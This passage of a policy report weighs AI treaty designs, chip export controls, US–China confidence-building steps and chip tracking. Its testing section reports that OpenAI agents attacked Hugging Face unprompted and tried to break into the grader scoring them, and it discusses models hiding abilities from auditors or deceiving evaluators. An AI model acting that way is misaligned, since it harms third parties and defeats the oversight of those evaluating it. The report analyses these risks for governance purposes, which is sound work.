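Amodei adds that researchers need capable models to study. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show much deception or cheating, while current ones offer a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This argument supports slowing down more clearly than it supports continuing development. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use, so researchers could still study them during a ban. Further training would let them study stronger models, but it would carry the risk that the MIRI team wants to avoid.

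More countries might join a treaty that lets them keep a frontier AI industry. Such a treaty would also give members something to trade, and Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. They cite a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The European Union already keeps AI systems that break its rules out of its market. If the United States and China jointly did the same, few exporters could afford to stay outside.

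No government has signed either kind of treaty, so it is only a hope that licensing would attract more members than a ban. Licensing may even require more trust in one respect, because auditors must examine the world's most valuable models, while inspectors enforcing a ban mostly need to confirm that nobody is training a frontier model.

Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, according to the Korea Times, but they share no common benchmark. A treaty could build on this practice by setting one.

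### Whether tests can find danger in time

Licensing frontier development depends on auditors recognising a dangerous model before it causes harm or is stolen. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of evaluating models is immature. A small change in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

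Even an accurate test score may be hard to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that although a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be more convincing than a quiz but much slower, and development might continue while governments waited for the result.

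Righetti's reassurance about failed tests also assumes that the model is trying to pass. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability, or behave well until the auditors leave. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. By Amodei's account, the agents also tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring their performance, so they had evidently worked out that something was scoring them. A treaty therefore cannot safely assume that a model won't tamper with its own test, though the incident does not prove that a model has hidden a dangerous ability from a safety auditor.

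Supporters of licensing argue that auditors with deep access don't have to rely on the abilities a model displays in ordinary tests. They can train it directly on a task, which makes an ability harder to hide, or look for warning signs in its internal workings. The second method is still weak. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require developers to show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but concede that nobody can do this in practice.

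Evaluators can watch the developer as well as the model. The embedded teams Amodei describes would examine training methods, check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. They might notice a problem like the Hugging Face attack even if no planned test covered it. But their role, as he presents it, is to verify, report and help assess, so someone else would need the power to stop training.

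A compute ceiling gives some protection when tests miss a danger, because it applies to every model regardless of its test score. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* include such a ceiling, but the conditional treaty does not. The protection weakens as algorithms improve, as it would under MIRI's lower ceiling.

Even good tests could come too late. Amodei warns that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He also says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. If so, a model could gain dangerous abilities between audits. Others doubt the acceleration. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American.

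Licensing can best guard against poor tests by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil propose. An inconclusive audit would then stop training, an outcome the conditional treaty leaves open. But auditors can't yet certify any frontier model as safe, so a strict version of this rule would halt much of the work that licensing is meant to allow. In the near term it would resemble MIRI's ban, except that a developer could resume as soon as it had convincing evidence of safety. A looser rule would let more work continue, but some dangerous models may pass.

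## The case for agreements among the countries that supply chips

A ban or a licensing treaty would do little unless China joined. The few countries that supply advanced chips, however, could limit other countries' compute without China's consent if they agreed on who may buy the chips and the machines that make them. American firms design most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML and equipment and materials from Japan. The memory comes mainly from South Korea.

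Countries that supply chips could refuse to sell to certain countries or companies, as export controls usually do. Or they could supply any buyer that accepts conditions, such as protecting model weights from theft, keeping a register of chips or admitting inspectors. Unlike refusal, conditional supply gives suppliers some say over the chips a buyer already has, as long as the buyer wants more chips and trusts the suppliers to deliver them.

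Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The United States came close to conditional supply in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the rule's purpose as giving large clusters of chips to countries and companies that accepted security measures. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement, limits on chip exports to particular countries, and security conditions for approved data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows how well the bargain would have worked.

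### Two older supplier groups

The closest precedent for denial is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept weapons and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc and China. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on lists of goods, and a government generally had to ask the committee for an exception before letting a company sell a listed item to a communist country, which any member could block.

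The committee had no power to punish anyone. Each government enforced the lists under its own law, some much more strictly than others. In 1957 Britain went against American wishes and dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China, and other members followed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. After the sales came to light in 1987, the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

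CoCom probably held back Soviet computing. Soviet engineers copied IBM's designs and stayed years behind, though historians disagree about how much of the gap came from export controls and how much from central planning. The members disbanded the committee in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group relies more on conditions. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year and published common export rules in 1978. Members sell listed nuclear goods only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards, which require it to account for its nuclear material and allow inspections. Since 1992 they have required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only those that use imported goods, unless the buyer is a recognised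 nuclear-weapon state.

The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines have no legal force of their own, so each government applies them through national law. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, which have agreed not to make a similar sale without consulting it first.

This made safeguards a normal condition of nuclear trade, but some buyers found ways around the rules. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan equipped a uranium-enrichment programme with parts from European firms, often choosing components that were not on any control list. Members have also made exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008 they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, largely because the United States wanted a nuclear deal with it. China joined in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, although several members thought the guidelines forbade it.

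### What the chip suppliers have signed

Today's nearest equivalent is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). Taiwan had only guest status at the founding, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

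Pax Silica's founding text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, contains no binding commitments. It sets out what the signatories "encourage", "believe" and "seek". They say they understand the importance of coordinating how they enforce their own controls, and that they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that this offer, unlike the Diffusion Rule, had no licensing requirements.

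The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more specific about what needs protecting. Its ten signatories are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In the text that Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, they agree to safeguard "sensitive technologies", including the means of producing them, from theft or acquisition by "hostile actors". They also agree to safeguard the ports, networks and energy systems that AI supply chains need. They resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

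- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The declaration does not list controlled goods or prohibited buyers, limit training, provide for inspections, or set rules for voting or leaving. Taiwan and the Netherlands, the two places that matter most for making advanced chips, did not sign it in November's first round. Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still reported ten signatories on 25 November.

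Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a $250 million fund that the State Department plans to create, and a system costing up to $50 million that would use cryptography to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The outlet could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved, or whether anyone had won the cargo contract. If the cargo system works, it might help suppliers trace chips in transit, but it would not show how buyers used them.

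### What the United States has imposed

The binding rules are national. Within a day of the signing, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, released a regulation on renting chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

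The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 at 16-bit precision:

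989 × 16 = 15,824, so 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

758 H100s is nearly 50 times the 16 H100-equivalents at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring a cluster. At half their peak speed, they would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A data centre could therefore rent a Chinese customer enough compute to train a model at that ceiling without triggering the new requirement.

The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the centre won't provide enough information, the government presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator later starts renting them to restricted companies. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced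 Computing* (2026).

America's partners face new limits too. Suppliers now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. They also need licences for the UAE, unless every firm involved is preapproved. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the new "authorized" status, so some may face immediate disruption. Within days of declaring a common cause, three of the ten signatories came under new American restrictions.

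The rule does make supply conditional to a small extent. For the five countries, American officials will consider how well a government enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with them. Direct sales to China have different conditions. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users, and the Chinese recipient must screen remote customers. These conditions protect American supply and exclude certain users, but they don't limit how large a model the buyer may train.

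### Why start with the suppliers

The strongest argument for starting with the supplier countries is speed. The November rule took effect within a week of its release, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify. A supplier group also needs few members and can leave out governments that would block it. CoCom shows that such a group can work for decades without a founding treaty if its members broadly agree about the threat.

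Governments can use powers they already have. American law even covers some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But those powers may not extend as far as Washington now claims. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. The bureau had also backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority.

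Export controls would also help a later treaty by creating records. In the five newly controlled countries, suppliers that use the exception for American-owned recipients must report each month what they shipped, how many chips, how powerful they are and who will use them. Inspectors would need the same information to build a register. Other governments are beginning to collect some of it. Shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

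Inspectors won't have to search later for any cluster that suppliers record or withhold now. The suppliers will also still have their controls if talks with China fail.

### What supplier agreements leave out

None of this limits frontier AI in the countries that build most of it. Pax Silica's members want to compete with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), and they have not promised one another to restrain their own AI development. A related declaration commits nearly three dozen countries to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). If the main danger is a model that escapes its makers' control, denying chips to China does not reduce the risk from models built in the United States.

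A longer lead could give American companies time to be careful, as supporters can argue, but the companies could also use that time to build more powerful models, and neither declaration stops them. The nuclear group has a similar double standard, since its nuclear-armed members kept their own weapons programmes outside safeguards. But most of its customers had at least promised not to build weapons, and no such promise exists for frontier AI.

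The present controls also do not provide for checks on what most chips are doing. The November rule applies mainly according to who the customer is. It exempts compute used only to recommend products or content to consumers, but the data centre or supplier establishes this by filing a report. A treaty that limited training would need much better evidence of how chips are used.

Denying China chips may also speed up the growth of its chip industry. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have more reason to buy domestic ones, and those purchases help fund better factories. This argument has some force, but China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the current controls. Supplier countries that take the risk seriously could sell China more chips while restricting the machines that make them.

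The supplier countries disagree about chipmaking machines, though. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the MATCH Act, a US bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. A group that needs consensus cannot tighten controls beyond what its most reluctant essential member accepts. If the United States acts alone, it risks alienating that member.

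American policy has also changed too often to support a long-term agreement. The United States issued the Diffusion Rule, abandoned it within months, eased restrictions on some sales to China in January 2026 and tightened access again in November. After trade talks with China, it also suspended for one year a rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A country that accepts inspections in exchange for chips needs some assurance that the next administration or trade dispute won't cut off its supply.

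### China's objection and the replies

The Chinese government objects to the whole approach. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and said "there should be no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng reported for The Epoch Times. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of a large market.

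American officials reply that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", as LatestLY quoted at its launch. Some members' ties with China offer some support for this claim. Australia agreed to hold an AI dialogue with Beijing within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. China also restricts technology. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December that both powers had done so over the past year, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

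The American reply is less convincing for the November rule, which singles out companies that are headquartered in China or whose owners are. China can also retaliate. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%.

### Whether the group could grow to include China

Rivals have joined supplier groups before. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because it also wanted fewer nuclear-armed states. Russia joined CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996, but that group has looser rules than CoCom did, and no member can veto another's sales.

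The nuclear precedent also differs because the treaty came first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for five years when the suppliers first met, so they could enforce a promise that many of their customers had already made. Chip suppliers would be trying to build a treaty out of export controls, which China regards as aimed at itself.

China would have little reason to join unless the treaty changed how Chinese companies qualify to buy chips. They can apply for a licence, but no safeguard they accept will guarantee approval. The treaty would have to give them a right to buy once inspectors confirmed that they were following the rules. That right would also have to survive changes of government in Washington, which a US regulation cannot ensure.

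The existing members would have to accept the same limits on training and the same inspections at home. American companies would probably resist this more than any rule on exports, because it would restrict their own models. China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors as well as its data centres, because rules that covered only imported chips would become less useful as Chinese production grew.

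That growth also limits how long the offer will appeal to Beijing. Access to foreign chips is still worth something because Chinese firms cannot yet make as many advanced chips as they want, but it will be worth less once they can. Washington also has reason to hesitate, because a government that sees its lead in compute as protection will not readily give up that lead in exchange for inspections.

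The supplier countries' proposed working group on security and resilience could write common rules for protecting model weights and reporting large clusters, then apply them first to members' own data centres. China would not have to agree, and it could see whether the members followed the rules before deciding whether to accept them too.

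## The case for limited US–China commitments first

China is unlikely to join an agreement built on American export controls, and neither government has offered to open its data centres to the other. The two governments could still start with commitments that don't restrict chips, such as warning each other about dangerous incidents, comparing ways of testing models, exchanging data and declaring where their largest computing facilities are.

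In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes the first of these steps as confidence-building measures. Rivals take such measures voluntarily to become more transparent to each other and to keep an accident from turning into a conflict. She doesn't count them as arms control because they include no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI development.

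The main reason to start with limited US–China commitments is that both leaders might agree to them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump, after meeting Xi in September 2026, said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to its rival. China has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Both positions rule out a compute ceiling, but an AI system that nobody controls could harm both countries, whichever is ahead.

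Officials and companies in both countries have also begun to worry about the same risks. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has published guidance that lists risks such as models deceiving their evaluators, escaping test environments and improving themselves. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, suggested in The Indian Express that the two countries start by cooperating on incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state groups. He expects competition over chips and computing power to make wider cooperation difficult.

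### What the two governments have agreed

On 20 September 2026, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that their governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. This kept the most contentious subject out of the talks, but a chip treaty would have to settle it.

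Trump and Xi took up the proposal in Washington a few days later. In a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry listed both in an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, also says AI "must be kept under human control". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

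The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. This difference does little harm, but the channel also needs a definition of an incident. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date, and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. For example, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about July's attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an American company.

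In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Bessent had said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported.

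The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

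Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. They would have to decide, for instance, which operations count as major. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced at a press conference the next day are also undefined. He said there that he wanted China to receive only "older chips" and could accept it receiving none, KJZZ reported. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

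### The experts' proposals

The idea of promising human control came partly from unofficial talks. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The experts found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary, published in August 2024. They also agreed that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima in November 2024 (Brookings, 2025), which made it an official commitment, although a very narrow one.

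In September 2026, two participants made proposals that went further, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise, a malfunctioning system might launch an attack that the other government mistook for a deliberate one.

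Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. Both governments would adopt the same definition of "meaningful human control", so that they couldn't apply the term to different degrees of autonomy. A military hotline would let one side explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other retaliated.

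These ideas come from the part of nuclear arms control that deals with crises. Reuters did not mention a training cap, a chip register or an inspectorate among them, and neither government had publicly endorsed them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear issues. The two governments have at least accepted the basic principle in that area.

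A hotline is of little use if nobody answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A swarm of AI agents could do a great deal in that time. The MIRI draft agreement gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. The United States and China could also set deadlines for their hotline, probably much shorter ones, without agreeing to any limits on chips.

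### Shared tests and declared facilities

Testing methods are easier to share than models. Each country could run the same tests on its own systems and report the results without giving the other access. Evaluators would learn which abilities the other government considers dangerous, and negotiators could later use the tests to set a treaty's thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite START as a precedent, under which Washington and Moscow exchanged data from missile test flights.

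But sharing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may teach the other side something about making one, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. The governments could reduce both risks by sharing general methods and keeping the most sensitive questions secret. They would still have to trust each other's reports. Zhao says Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that China's rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories during development. American regulation doesn't currently require such a role either.

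That trust is scarce. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

Declaring large facilities would do more to prepare for a chip treaty. Each government could list its biggest data centres with their locations, power supplies and numbers of AI chips, and the other could check the list against satellite images and sales records. The list would give inspectors a starting point, though it would not show what the chips were doing or whether hidden sites existed.

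Neither government's account of the September summit mentions such a list. Providing one would be a larger concession than it sounds, because a truthful Chinese declaration might reveal smuggled chips and help Washington tighten its controls. The Soviet Union resisted this kind of disclosure for years, so negotiators in the first talks on limiting long-range missiles worked largely from American figures for Soviet forces. When Moscow supplied its own figures in the late 1970s, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semyonov reportedly remarked that this had undone 400 years of Russian history.

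Supporters of a ban also accept early steps. Scher and colleagues call their agreement an "end goal", and Appendix C of the MIRI draft sets out stages for reaching it from present conditions. They could therefore support the same first measures as people who think a treaty is premature, but they would judge each measure by whether it led to the next.

A declaration of facilities would do much more than an incident channel to bring the MIRI agreement closer, because it would begin the work of locating chips. Shared tests would also help, because the draft agreement relies on testing to show when its limits need revising. A promise to keep humans in charge of military operations may well prevent a war, but it would not help bring about the agreement.

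### Whether small US–Soviet agreements led to larger ones

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. Less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement is the nearest precedent for the AI channel. In May 1972 they signed rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies, and a day later they signed SALT I, which set their first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences. They did not sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty until 1987, or START until 1991.

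The order of these agreements is only limited evidence that each made the next one possible. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, well before the hotline, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably helped to produce both agreements. The accident agreement grew out of the SALT talks, so in that case negotiations over a large agreement produced a small one. Meanwhile, by later estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added warheads.

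The history of inspections better supports the step-by-step approach. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 promised to announce their large military exercises in Europe, and could choose to invite observers. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 made these commitments firmer and let states inspect one another's exercises with no right of refusal. It was the first time Moscow had accepted foreign inspectors on Soviet soil to check on its armed forces. A year later it accepted far more intrusive inspections under the 1987 missile treaty. Washington and Moscow also set up nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987, which later carried the notices required by their arms treaties.

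Practice with small commitments evidently made the later treaties easier to run, but it is less clear that it made leaders want them. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting to reduce the burden of military spending and improve relations with the West. Without him, the modest rules on military exercises might not have led to further agreements.

A limited agreement can also reduce the pressure for a broader one. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground, the public worried less about radioactive fallout. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before. A comprehensive test ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

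Moscow also accepted limits on its missiles only once it had roughly caught up in numbers. China is still behind in advanced chips and could refuse a limit that kept it there. It already reasons this way about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia "neither fair nor realistic" while China's arsenal is much smaller than theirs. If Beijing applies the same reasoning to compute, it may want to build many more data centres before it discusses a limit.

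Even successful agreements can lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild the old system of treaties now that there are three major nuclear powers.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of the gradual approach can point out that nothing agreed so far reduces anyone's compute. Companies can keep buying chips, training larger models and publishing their weights while diplomats work out what counts as an incident. Scher and colleagues worry that chips will spread, supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen and AI will begin to speed up its own development.

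The American and Soviet governments took nine years to get from the hotline to their first limits on missiles. A missile launcher was still one launcher at the end of that time, but a unit of compute would be worth far more. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as the MIRI team assumes, the gain over nine years is:

3⁹ ≈ 20,000

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. Governments that waited that long would also have to find many more chips.

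Supporters of small steps can reply that these do not delay the larger treaty, because no government is offering to sign it. If a disaster changed leaders' minds, officials who already had a working channel, shared definitions and lists of facilities could negotiate much faster. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Straits Times that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built".

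This reply is persuasive for steps that produce something a treaty could use, such as a count of chips. It is less persuasive for general declarations, which may use up political attention without producing anything lasting. The Cold War treaties also did not wait for trust, since inspections let each side sign without it. The September accounts give a date only for more talks. The two governments could guard against drift by also setting deadlines for next steps, such as opening the incident channel and exchanging a first list of large data centres.

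China also has to believe that the later steps will benefit it. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A government that sees the talks this way has reason to accept a hotline, which requires no concessions, and to refuse to disclose where its chips are.

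## Whether all AI chips can be accounted for

A government that received its rival's list of data centres would want to know what the list left out. Inspectors could find out for new chips by counting them at the few plants that make them. Chips already sold are harder to account for. By the end of 2025 they had the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s, and their owners mostly don't disclose where the chips are.

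### Following a new chip

An AI chip begins as a blank silicon wafer. Lithography machines print circuits on it, and ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns. TSMC fabricates about 90% of the world's most advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculating. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins logic and memory in one package using a process called CoWoS, which no other company offers at comparable scale.

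Inspectors could monitor any of these steps, but packaging looks like the best place. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, since most of that goes into phones and other computers. Inspectors at a logic plant would have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger flow, while those at a CoWoS line could register each one as it passes, because nearly all the chips there are AI chips.

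Memory deliveries provide another check on the chip registry. Each model of AI chip needs a known amount of memory, so if the three memory makers delivered far more than the registered chips contain, someone might be packaging unregistered chips elsewhere.

Inspectors would have many new chips to track. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Inspectors would also have to account for many chips that were still being made when the treaty took effect. A logic wafer takes about 16 weeks to become a shipped chip, so wafers started just before the MIRI draft took effect would still be turning into chips almost until its 120-day deadline for registering clusters. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership figures.

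Control over chips gets looser after packaging. Server makers build the chips into machines, which distributors or cloud companies may handle before they reach a data centre. Weeks or months can pass before anyone switches the machines on. Most known smuggling happens between packaging and this first use.

### How many chips go missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

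The researchers used two methods to estimate how many chips have been diverted. They first added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. They also estimated how many sellers operate in China's grey market and how much each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses. In the first, the researchers assume that between 10% and 80% of diversion has come to light, and they take their central value of 25% partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

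Two cases make up most of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Still, comparing import records with an on-site count revealed the Megaspeed discrepancy, and a chip register would make that comparison routine.

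Earlier estimates were lower but equally uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for all of 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

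These quantities are too small for Chinese companies to catch up with American ones. They matter more for enforcing a ban, because 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill 66 data centres of 10,000 each. But the chips mostly moved through many sellers, and a secret project would have to gather them in one place or link them.

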